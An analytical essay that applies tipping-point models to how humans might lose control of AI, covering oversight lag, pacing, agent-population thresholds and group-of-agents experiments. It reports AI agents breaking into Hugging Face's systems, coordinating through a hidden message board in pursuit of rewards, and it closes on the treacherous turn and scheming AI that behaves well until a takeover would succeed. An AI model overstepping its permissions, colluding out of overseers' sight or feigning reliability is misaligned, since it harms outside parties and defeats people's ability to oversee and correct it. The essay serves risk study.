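
### The critical rate of a moving fold

The linear model assumes that the pull towards the equilibrium keeps growing with distance right up to the threshold. In most systems it weakens first. Ashwin and colleagues therefore also study the fold equation with a moving equilibrium:

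dx/dt = (x + λ)² − m

Here λ is the condition that changes, and m is now a fixed number. The stable equilibrium is at x = −λ − √m and the threshold is at x = −λ + √m. As λ rises, both move but stay 2√m apart, so the system never reaches a bifurcation. The recovery rate is 2√m at every fixed value of λ.

Now let λ rise steadily at speed r, and measure the state from a point that moves along with it, by writing y = x + λ. Then

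dy/dt = y² − (m − r)

This is the fold from the ball-in-a-well calculation, turned upside down and with m − r in place of m. Relative to the moving point, the stable state is at y = −√(m − r) and the threshold is at y = +√(m − r). They meet and vanish when r = m. The critical rate is therefore m, and below it the recovery rate is 2√(m − r).

The critical rate is m because that is the system's maximum speed towards its equilibrium, which it reaches exactly halfway to the threshold. Beyond the halfway point, the further the system trails, the more slowly it moves towards the equilibrium. An equilibrium that moves faster than m will therefore leave the system behind permanently if it keeps moving for long enough. The linear rule, k·R, would put the critical rate at 2√m × 2√m = 4m, four times too high.

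With m = 1, the numbers are:

| Speed r | Actual lag | Lag in the linear model | Recovery rate while moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

Rate-induced tipping can produce critical slowing down. If the speed of change increases slowly enough for the system to settle at each speed, recovery slows just as it does before an ordinary fold. But recovery slows only while conditions are changing. Someone who froze conditions to run a careful test would measure a healthy recovery rate of 2 every time.

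The critical rate also depends on where the system starts. If an earlier disturbance has already moved the system three quarters of the way to the threshold, then with m = 1 it tips at any speed above 0.75.

Moving λ faster than the critical rate causes tipping only if λ also moves far enough. In the equation, the shift in λ needed to carry a system from its resting equilibrium to the threshold is 8.8 units at a speed of 1.1, 3.1 at a speed of 2, and 2.1 at a speed of 10. A shift of less than 2, the distance between equilibrium and threshold, does not cause tipping at any speed. Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues find the same pattern in a more general model, where larger changes have lower critical rates.

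### Warnings that come late

Real changes usually speed up and then level off. Ritchie and Sieber gave λ an S-shaped path, rising by 3 units in total, and set m = 1. A parameter ε controls how steep the path is, and the system tips if ε exceeds 4/3. At that value, λ rises at its steepest by 3 units per unit of time, which is three times the critical rate for steady movement. The system can only just avoid tipping at this value, because the steep part is so short.

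They then added weak noise to a ramp with ε = 1.25, slightly too gentle to tip the system by itself. With the noise, about 36% of runs escaped over the threshold. At time zero, the ramp is steepest and the system's path comes closest to the boundary between returning and escaping. The usual indicators would need to rise well before then to give good warning, but the autocorrelation had only just begun to rise at time zero, and the variance rose noticeably only afterwards.

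The escapes also came late, peaking at about t = 1.5, three times the system's recovery time at rest. By then λ had completed more than 99% of its rise, so an observer might well have thought the danger was over. Both indicators rose before this peak, and in that sense they gave a warning.

"Late warning" is therefore a more accurate description of rate-induced tipping than "no warning". How late the warning comes depends on the case. In the model, weaker noise delays the escapes further, while strong noise and a steep ramp together remove most of the delay.

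The result probably makes the indicators look somewhat more useful than they would be in practice. Ritchie and Sieber calculated them at each instant from the whole spread of possible runs, including runs that were already escaping. Someone watching a single lake or government has only one history and must estimate variance from a stretch of past data. That would add delay, and the time between the indicators' first rise and the peak of escapes is already short. Researchers have since proposed other signals for systems under fast forcing.

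### How fast AI capability is growing

The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. In March 2025, the paper reported that time horizons were doubling about every seven months.

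That pace has since picked up. In January, an update by METR (2026) gave a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for the period from 2023 on. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months. By then, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

Suppose a government or company takes 12 months to fit its oversight to a new level of AI capability. This figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured the delay. In the linear model, capability that doubles every seven months doubles 1.7 times in that period, so oversight always fits models with time horizons about a third as long as the current ones. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, oversight trails by 3.3 doublings, or a factor of ten.

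| Institutional delay | Lag if capability doubles every 7 months | Lag if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.4 doublings (1.3-fold) | 0.8 doublings (1.8-fold) |
| 12 months | 1.7 doublings (3.3-fold) | 3.3 doublings (10-fold) |
| 24 months | 3.4 doublings (11-fold) | 6.7 doublings (100-fold) |

The institution in the middle row would have to halve its delay, to about six months, to get back to a threefold lag. An institution that did not adjust to the change in pace would trail much further behind, even though it was no slower than before.

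A tenfold lag in time horizon doesn't mean that AI is ten times harder to control. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, can be scored by a computer, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human completion times come from skilled people new to the project, and AI does worse on messier work. A 27-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can replace an experienced employee for 27 hours, let alone escape its overseers for that long.

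ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These results are fairly good news for the argument about lag, which depends on how fast time horizons grow rather than how long they are.

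Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more serious objection by comparing projections based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. At a success rate of 80%, the projected time horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections imply. If control depends on what AI can do in messy real settings, the equilibrium may be moving more slowly than a doubling time of 3.6 months suggests. Research at two AI companies is also a narrow sample, but it is closer to those settings than a set of test problems is.

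AI progress may be speeding up because AI now helps to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's commentary on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and sees no bottleneck that would stop it.

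Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR says that much of it has more than one plausible interpretation. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone would be consistent with a single jump in capability followed by progress at the old rate, but the unreleased models make a lasting acceleration the better explanation.

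### When a lag becomes a loss of control

This view describes a tipping point only if there is some lag beyond which humans can no longer catch up. A growing lag alone is not tipping. In the linear model, a system can trail its equilibrium at a constant distance forever without harm.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, come closest to writing the view down. They define a capability–control gap,

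G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where the first term stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and the second for people's ability to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt them. If AI capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. But they stress that a widening gap does not establish that control is inadequate. Safeguards may have enough margin to absorb it, and an unchanging gap may already be unsafe. They introduce a critical gap, G_crit, at which control would become inadequate, and give it no number.

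The two quantities also lack a common scale on which to subtract one from the other. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the choice of scale affects how fast the gap appears to grow. On METR's measure, for example, if oversight stays 12 months behind a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, the gap in hours grows tenfold every year, while the gap in doublings stays at 3.3. Whether this is a runaway process depends on whether oversight gets harder with each extra hour or with each doubling, which nobody knows.

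They also compare the time between important changes to AI systems with the time it takes to assess a change and respond. When assessment and response take longer, control lags. This need not end badly, because existing restrictions may already cover the change, or the developer may delay deployment until a response is ready. If the developer does wait, the case differs from the peat soil model, in which the equilibrium moves whether or not the soil keeps up.

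In the fold equation, the danger comes from the far half of the well, where a system that trails further catches up more slowly. This suggests checking whether falling further behind makes it harder for people to catch up, rather than whether the gap is widening.

Dependence is the most plausible reason why falling further behind might make it harder to catch up. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a human reviewer can exercise control only with usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene, and a way of changing the outcome. The further an AI's work is beyond the reviewer's understanding, the less its output counts as usable evidence. The reviewer may then rely on another AI to do the checking, while the organisation builds the system into more of its work, so that it becomes harder to switch off each month. There is fairly good evidence, including the Turkish school experiment,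 that people lose skills they hand over to AI. But skill loss is only one part of the feedback, and no study has measured whether institutions that are far behind catch up faster or slower than those that are slightly behind.

Adaptation has caught up in at least one small case. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its time horizon page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, because the models had become too good for them. By November it had added much longer tasks and could report a time horizon of 27 hours. The repair took about six months, or nearly two doublings at the current pace, so one capable organisation was able to recover from a lag of that size. The full title of METR's November report nevertheless says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

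AI that does AI research is the other candidate, and the evidence for it is stronger. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks recent progress greatly strengthens the case for the link from models to labour. Labour has also roughly doubled the speed of progress without running out of computing power, which rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Davidson concludes that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected,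 but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

In the equation, though, this feedback raises r, the speed of the equilibrium. It can push that speed past a critical rate that already exists, but it does not create a new threshold, because it does not make oversight catch up more slowly.

AI could also raise that critical rate by helping people evaluate and monitor other AI systems. If it sped up oversight as much as it speeds up capability research, the lag would stay the same. At present, it seems to help capability research more. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models more easily on work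 that a computer can check, such as coding, than on work that needs judgement, and oversight needs a lot of judgement. These results cover only two kinds of task, so they are weak evidence of a rising lag.

Applied to AI, the test described by Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues is whether today's institutions would regain control if the AI systems of 2029 arrived tomorrow. If they would never regain it, then some speed of progress is too fast. If they would regain it after some bad years, there may be no dangerous speed, though some speeds would be more painful than others. The compost bomb suggests an exception, since those bad years might do permanent harm even if institutions were bound to recover eventually. People who hold this view seem to assume that today's institutions would fail the test, which is a reasonable guess for AI far more capable than people but much less obvious for AI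 a few doublings ahead.

Slowing recovery gives a timely warning only if the speed of change rises slowly compared with recovery. METR's estimate of the doubling time roughly halved between two reports published 20 months apart, which is not slow for an institution that takes a year to adjust. A late warning, like the one in Ritchie and Sieber's noisy runs, seems more likely. The lag in adaptation might be easier to monitor than the recovery rate, for instance by recording how many months pass between the appearance of a dangerous capability and the first safeguard that works against it.

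### Pacing as a remedy

If speed is the problem, the obvious remedy is to slow down. The same AI capabilities could be dangerous if they arrived over two years but safe over ten. Climate researchers draw a similar conclusion about warming. Controlling its rate is often more important than controlling its peak, according to the University of Exeter's summary.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company delayed it to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

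The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In the group's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the plan a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. The estimated postponement is much shorter than the six-week delay because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue in the meantime.

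In the linear model, a lasting limit on the speed of progress helps much more than a single pause. With an institutional delay of 12 months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, even a complete six-week stop would reduce the lag only from 3.3 doublings to about 3.0, and the lag would grow back once progress resumed. Permanently halving the speed of progress would permanently halve the lag.

Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which applies to research that improves the capabilities of later models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested 60-day and 14-day waits in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126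 days, and the 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. The comparison assumes a cliff, which nobody has located. But when the critical rate is unknown, a token reduction in speed gives little reassurance.

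These estimates measure only how much later AI capabilities will arrive. The lag also depends on what people do with the time. Six weeks of concentrated security work could close a particular gap at Anthropic even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date. That benefit would be hard to see from outside, and it would not help institutions that had no part in the work, such as a legislature that still has to pass a law.

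How much slowing is enough therefore depends on how fast people can adapt, and opinions differ widely. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement, and Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to seek one. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for less. It calls on the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, which it says do not yet exist.

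Slowing AI down can also go wrong. Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues show that when conditions have moved a system close to a fold, reversing them too quickly can tip it on the way back. Delaying the training of new models carries little risk of this kind, because it takes away nothing that people already use. Suddenly withdrawing AI from hospitals or power companies that had come to depend on it would be riskier, since their staff would need time to take the work back.

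## The view that a chance event or sudden shock ends control

On this view, humans could lose control of AI through bad luck or a single large shock, without years of decline first. This could happen even while institutions are working well and keeping up. For example, someone might give an AI system the wrong permissions on the day its monitoring fails, or a fault might spread through thousands of connected agents before anyone can stop it. Slowing AI down gives people more time, but extra time does not by itself prevent such accidents.

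In the ball-and-well picture, the well's shape and position do not change. A chance event corresponds to noise-induced tipping, and a large disturbance corresponds to shock-induced tipping.

### How long chance takes

In the fold equation with m = 1, the equilibrium is at x = 1 and the threshold is at x = −1. To reach the threshold, noise has to carry the system uphill against a pull of 1 − x². Adding up that pull over the whole distance gives the height of the barrier, ΔU = 4/3. The physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out how long a system takes on average to cross such a barrier when the noise is weak. Ritchie and Sieber use the formula

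expected wait = C·exp(ΔU/D)

where D is the strength of the noise and C depends on how sharply the well and the top of the barrier curve. For this system, C = π.

| Noise strength D | Expected wait (time units) | Recovery rate | Variance | Autocorrelation at Δt = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 trillion | 2 | 0.025 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 million | 2 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 2,500 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.82 |

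Doubling the noise from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the wait almost 800 times shorter. The recovery rate stays at 2 because it depends only on the shape of the well.

Layers of safeguards behave in a similar way. If a disaster requires five independent safeguards to fail on the same day, and each fails one day in ten, the disaster happens about once in 100,000 days. If each fails one day in five, it happens about once in 3,000 days. Staff would notice that individual safeguards were failing twice as often, but probably not that the disaster had become 32 times as likely.

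With constant noise and a well that doesn't change, the risk of tipping per unit of time stays the same. When the expected wait is 2,500 time units, the chance of tipping in the next 100 is about 4%, whether the system has already lasted for 100 units or 100,000. There is no gradual approach to a tipping point that monitoring could detect.

If the yearly risk of an accident that ends control is steady, slowing AI down at a dangerous stage increases the total risk unless people use the extra time to make accidents less likely. A 1% yearly risk adds up to about 10% over 10 years and 18% over 20.

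Erosion and chance can also work together. If m falls from 1 to 0.63, the barrier halves. With D = 0.1, the expected wait before tipping drops from 1.9 million time units to about 3,100, while the recovery rate falls only from 2 to 1.6. Critical slowing down does occur, but an observer might easily dismiss a one-fifth drop in the recovery rate, even though tipping has become about 600 times as likely.

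Nobody has measured a barrier or a noise strength for human control of AI. Kramers' formula also assumes that the random disturbances are small and independent, which is doubtful for software because thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake at the same moment.

### The abrupt warmings of the last ice age

The Dansgaard–Oeschger events are the best-known candidates for noise-induced tipping in nature. During the last ice age, Greenland repeatedly warmed by 5 to 16.5 °C within a few decades and then cooled again over centuries or millennia.

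In *Tipping points*, Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) looked for warnings of these events in a temperature record preserved by oxygen isotopes in an ice core from northern Greenland. They first simulated two kinds of jump, one in which a changing condition carried the system towards a fold and another in which the condition stayed constant and noise alone caused the jump. Variance and autocorrelation rose only before the jump at the fold.

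They then made the same calculations for the ice core and found no significant rise in variance and autocorrelation before any of the warmings (17 in the paper's text, 25 in a caption). The intervals between warmings also fitted an exponential distribution, as they would if the chance of a warming stayed constant over time. From these results they concluded that noise caused the warmings, and they added that such events have "very limited predictability".

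They also argue that a rise in only one of the two indicators is not a warning of a fold. For example, stronger noise in an unchanged well raises the variance but does not change the autocorrelation, as in the table above.

Other researchers have drawn different conclusions from the same ice. Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues (2011), in *Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, found weak warning signals when they averaged across the events, and thought a bifurcation was the better explanation. *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials* (2015) showed that such an average can mislead, because fluctuations seem to grow before the next warming if it includes the rapid cooling at the start of each cold period. The paper still found that fluctuations grew before several individual warmings, and concluded that the events were partly noise-induced.

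Later studies found more early warning signals by concentrating on fluctuations that last only decades. Hummel, Boers and Rypdal (2025), in *Inconclusive early warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events across Greenland ice cores*, checked those results against six records from four drilling sites. They found fewer signals than the earlier studies had, and the signs of slower recovery were less consistent than those of larger fluctuations. Two of the three researchers had reported such signals in earlier work, which makes their caution more persuasive.

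*Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (Sørbye, Myrvoll-Nilsen and Rue, 2026) offers an explanation for some of the disagreement. Two earlier analyses assumed that the noise kept a constant strength, so growing noise could look like slowing recovery. When Sørbye and colleagues let the variance change separately, they found no clear rise in autocorrelation before any of 17 warmings. But nine of the 17 records contain fewer than 300 measurements, so they could have missed a real but modest slowing.

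All these studies infer recovery from natural fluctuations. Lohmann (2025), in *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, measured it more directly from the climate's response to volcanic eruptions. Single eruptions differ too much to compare, so Lohmann averaged the response over hundreds of them, using eight measurements from the ice. The response shortly before a warming was the same as the response long before one, so there was no sign of slowing. Before the abrupt coolings that ended the mild periods, three of the eight measurements showed a stronger response that lasted about two years longer.

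Lohmann's test is the most convincing of these, because it does not depend on assumptions about the noise. It suggests that chance played a large part in the warmings, while the coolings look more like the approach to a bifurcation. The test is not conclusive, because recovery can slow in a variable that nobody measures, as Boerlijst and colleagues showed with their fish model. Most of Lohmann's eight measurements also showed rising variance before the warmings, although with weak confidence.

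Researchers have studied the same few dozen events for more than a decade and still disagree about their mechanism. A loss of control over AI might happen only once, so there would be no past cases to average.

### Whether a chance escape leaves a sign

Ecologists have also debated, in general terms, whether chance switches between stable states have early warning signals. In 2013, John Drake proposed some, and Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings replied that there are none.

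Part of the difficulty is that selecting records in hindsight can create false warning signs. If a researcher collects only records that end in a jump, each one includes the system's climb to the threshold, during which successive measurements stay on the same side of the equilibrium and move further from it. This raises variance and autocorrelation, even though the system's stability never changed. Boettiger and colleagues warn that collapses caused purely by chance can produce spurious correlations, which mislead some statistical methods more easily than others.

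The climb toward the threshold is a poor warning because it lasts only a few recovery times and most climbs fall short. In the fold equation with D = 0.2, noise carries the system halfway to the threshold about once every 22 time units, and the system falls back about 99 times in 100. An alarm set at the halfway point would therefore give roughly a hundred false alarms for every escape, and leave little time to act on the true one.

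*Anticipating regime shifts in gene expression* (Sharma, Dutta and Gupta, 2015) compared the two kinds of transition in a simulated gene whose protein switches the gene on. The usual indicators predicted jumps at a bifurcation more easily than jumps caused by noise, and how well they worked depended strongly on the kind of noise. This result fits the argument above, though it comes from only one simulated system.

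If chance switches can't be predicted, Boettiger and colleagues suggest either preparing for them or making them less likely. For AI, making them less likely would mean adding safeguards that fail independently and reducing the everyday errors those safeguards have to catch.

### One large blow, or a small patch that spreads

Whether a shock tips the system depends on the shock's size relative to the distance to the threshold. In the fold equation with m = 1, that distance is 2. The system recovers fully from a push of 1.9 units towards the threshold, but a push of 2.1 units tips it. Tests with small pushes beforehand would show the same healthy recovery in both cases.

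Boettiger and colleagues describe lakes that contain an invasive water plant and the weevils that eat it. Repeated flooding switches these lakes between having a lot of the plant and having little. Someone who studied only the plant and the weevils could not see the next switch coming, but someone who watched the weather might. They make the same point about managers, who cannot predict a shock whose cause lies outside the area they watch.

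A large system can also tip because a disturbance converts one small part of it, which then converts its neighbours. Boettiger and colleagues summarise work by Golan Bel and others on models of dry landscapes in which each location can be bare or covered in plants. In such landscapes, plants help nearby plants and compete with those further away.

The vegetation on one side and the bare ground on the other both affect a location on the edge of a bare patch. At the Maxwell point, the level of stress above which bare patches can spread, the two effects balance and the edge doesn't move. Above that level, locations far from the edge can still be stable and recover normally, because their own folds may be at much higher stress.

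The whole landscape may then change gradually even though each location changes abruptly. The change is observable at the edge of the patch, but average recovery across the landscape would show little sign of it until the patch was large.

A local failure might spread in this way among AI systems that share software, passwords and data. If a company had thousands of well-behaved agents and one compromised group, it would matter most whether that group grew or shrank.

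### A population threshold for AI agents

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) ask that question about misaligned agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such agents might gain access to other people's computers and use them to run more agents, while defenders find and shut down some of the existing ones.

Crawley and Tanaka first suppose that each agent works alone. In each round of length τ, an agent's attempt to add others succeeds with probability q, and each success adds κ agents on average. A fraction μ of the existing agents is lost. For a population of N agents, this gives

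τ·dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if q is above μ/κ and shrinks if q is below μ/κ. The population's size, N, doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks, because doubling N doubles both gains and losses.

Humans have control when the population of escaped agents is zero, and the recovery rate of that state is (μ − κq)/τ. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.25, a group of escaped agents shrinks by 63% in about 7 rounds if q is 0.10, in 20 rounds if q is 0.20, and in 100 rounds if q is 0.24. This slowing of recovery as q rises is critical slowing down. If agents work alone and their capability rises gradually, defenders should find each outbreak harder to clear than the last.

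Collaboration changes the result. If the agents share what they discover and make one joint attempt per round, the probability of success p(N) depends on how many there are:

τ·dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

Crawley and Tanaka derive a form for p(N) by treating the attempt as a search through a branching set of possible steps, where more agents can explore more branches. If p(N) = 1 − 0.9·N^(−0.05), one agent succeeds 10% of the time. With μ/κ = 0.25 as before, the population breaks even when 0.9·N^(−0.05) = 0.75, which gives N = 1.2²⁰, or about 38 agents.

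| Agents N | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Average change per round (κ = 1, μ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −15% |
| 10 | 20% | −5% |
| 38 | 25% | 0% |
| 100 | 29% | +4% |
| 1,000 | 36% | +11% |

Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect. It occurs in animals that need others of their kind to survive, so small groups die out and large ones grow.

The individual agent is the same in the top and bottom rows of the table. A laboratory that tested one agent, or ten, would see the group shrink every time. If it then deployed 100 agents and they became misaligned together, the population would start past the threshold. This would be shock-induced tipping, with the size of the deployment as the shock. Crawley and Tanaka recommend testing successively larger groups because those tests would show the decline getting slower.

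The exact threshold means little. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a "toy theory" and do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold. With different values, they get a threshold of 463 agents. The result is extremely sensitive to the exponent for how much collaboration helps, which nobody has measured for the task in question. Changing this exponent from 0.05 to 0.025 raises the threshold from 38 agents to about 1,470, and changing it to 0.1 lowers the threshold to about 6.

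The model's other assumptions may matter even more. In the model, defenders remove the same fraction of agents however many there are, but a large group would probably be easier to notice. If the fraction removed rises quickly enough as the group grows, the threshold disappears. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power. But a modest gain in individual ability lowers the threshold sharply, to about 12 agents if a single agent succeeds 15% of the time instead of 10%.

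The equation also describes the average population, which hides the role of chance. Suppose each joint attempt succeeds or fails for the whole group at once. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.25, the group grows by 75% after a success and shrinks by 25% after a failure. A few lucky groups raise the average, while most groups of 50 or 100 shrink. A typical group would tend to grow only if it had more than roughly 490 agents. But a small group can still grow by luck, since a group of 20 has about a 1 in 18 chance of succeeding twice in a row, which would take it to 61.

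The model's most useful lesson is that tests on small groups of agents may not reveal what large groups can do. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results on cybersecurity-related tasks cover groups of at most 16.

### Two experiments on groups of agents

A temporary shock can have lasting effects only if the system has another state to settle into. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether groups of language models have such a state, and their results differ.

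De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of agents a choice between two opinions. At each step, they told one agent what all the others currently thought and asked for its own view. They tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opinions. The probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

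where m now stands for the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly an agent conforms to the majority, and h measures the model's own preference.

If conformity is strong enough compared with the members' own preference, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members would not choose if they started evenly split. De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, it could happen for more than 60% of the opinion pairs.

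They also tried to tip groups of 50 by adding stubborn agents that never changed their minds. On a contested question about sex and gender, 35 stubborn agents reversed the group's view, and the change lasted after they left. On renewable energy, the group returned to its original view once the stubborn agents left, even when there had been 225 of them.

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) used a task closer to real oversight. Groups of 12 agents, all running the same small model, decided whether to pass security alerts to a human or dismiss them. The agents met in pairs and remembered only their last five meetings. Later, the experimenters replaced some of the agents with adversaries that always voted to dismiss.

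The adversaries raised the rate at which honest agents dismissed alerts, but even after 30 rounds of pressure, as after 5, average behaviour moved back towards its original level once the adversaries had gone. Individual groups still fluctuated. In four runs, the experimenters removed the adversaries after at least three quarters of the honest agents had been dismissing alerts for three rounds in a row. All four groups left that condition and later re-entered it without any adversaries present. A group observed only at such a moment could therefore seem permanently taken over when it was just fluctuating around a single stable state.

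The two results are less contradictory than they seem. In both, a second stable state requires agents to respond to their peers so steeply that a small shift in the group's behaviour produces a larger shift in the next round of choices. In the equation of De Marzo and colleagues, this means β must be above 1. Magistrali and Shani estimated that the corresponding steepness in their groups was at most 0.904, but the uncertainty range extends above 1, so they can't rule out a second state.

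The set-ups also differ in ways that could explain the result. De Marzo and colleagues showed each agent the whole group's opinion, while Magistrali and Shani let agents learn only from recent partners. "Misaligned" is also a strong word for either outcome, because an opinion that goes against a model's usual preference need not be harmful, and the main security alert was a borderline case in which dismissal was not clearly wrong. The experiments show that a group's ability to recover from a shock depends on the model, the question and how its members communicate, so results from one group of agents may not apply to another.

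### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for public use. OpenAI and METR each published an investigation in August. Crawley and Tanaka cite both and write that the agents set up a message board inside OpenAI's infrastructure, shared their discoveries and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems. The agents did this in pursuit of rewards and adopted goals that their developers had not intended.

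This does not look much like a chance escape. The kicks in Kramers' formula are aimless, and most of them cancel out. The agents' actions pushed in a common direction and built on one another, so a formula for independent kicks would make such an event seem far less likely than it was. Luck may have decided when it happened, for instance through which agent found a weakness first. But agents with the same abilities and the same incentive might well have found another route later. (An AI that sets out to take control, and picks its moment, would be less random still.)

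Whether the attack was a shock depends on where one draws the system's boundary. It was a shock to Hugging Face, because it came from outside and could have happened without any earlier change in the company's own condition. For OpenAI, the disturbance came from systems it was running itself, which is closest to a local seed, a failure of control in one place that could have spread.

For society as a whole, the incident was a disturbance, not a transition. People discovered and investigated it, and by September OpenAI was reporting on the 10,000 agents it had assigned to a mathematics problem. In a system-wide transition, the failure would have sustained itself, for example because the agents added new ones faster than people could shut them down. People would also have been unable to restore control, or able to do so only at extreme cost, which is the threshold in the *International AI Safety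 Report 2026*.

A contained incident shows that a kind of failure is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how often to expect one. If such incidents occur at random at a steady rate, observing one in a year is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 40 years to five or six a year. Estimating the risk of a permanent loss of control would also require knowing how much higher the barrier to it is, because the expected waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier's height.

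In *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels connects the incident to a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes a point at which AI systems achieve their objectives whether or not people agree with them. Russell adds that "these are not sharp transitions". If he is right, single incidents are a poor guide to when the transition happens, and the language of shocks and thresholds may not describe it well.

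Russell also recounts a conversation with the head of an AI company, who expects governments to intervene only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl and regards that as the best case. A shock that falls short of the threshold could therefore strengthen control by prompting governments to intervene. In the fold equation with D = 0.1, raising m by a fifth makes the expected wait about 60 times longer. Even a modest improvement in safeguards after an incident could therefore greatly reduce the risk of a later escape, if it came before the next large shock.

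## The view that an AI waits and then makes a bid for control

On this view, overseers lose control of an AI system because it makes a bid for control, a deliberate attempt to take power from them, and chance plays little part. A system that would gain from control behaves well while a bid would probably fail, and makes one once it would probably succeed. Until then, its overseers see a reliable system.

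The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his story, driverless trucks crash and military drones fire at civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgement, and smarter machines have fewer accidents, so people reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a much more general AI and test it carefully in an isolated environment, where its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows. They release it, and the results are disastrous. The lesson had been true of every earlier system, but Bostrom thinks there is a pivot point beyond which greater intelligence makes an AI more dangerous.

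On this view, the AI changes its behavior once it can get away with doing so. According to the *Treacherous Turn* entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, a weak agent may do best by cooperating and trading with others. Once it is strong enough, it can take what it wants by force and resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines a closely related idea, the schemer, which is an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later.

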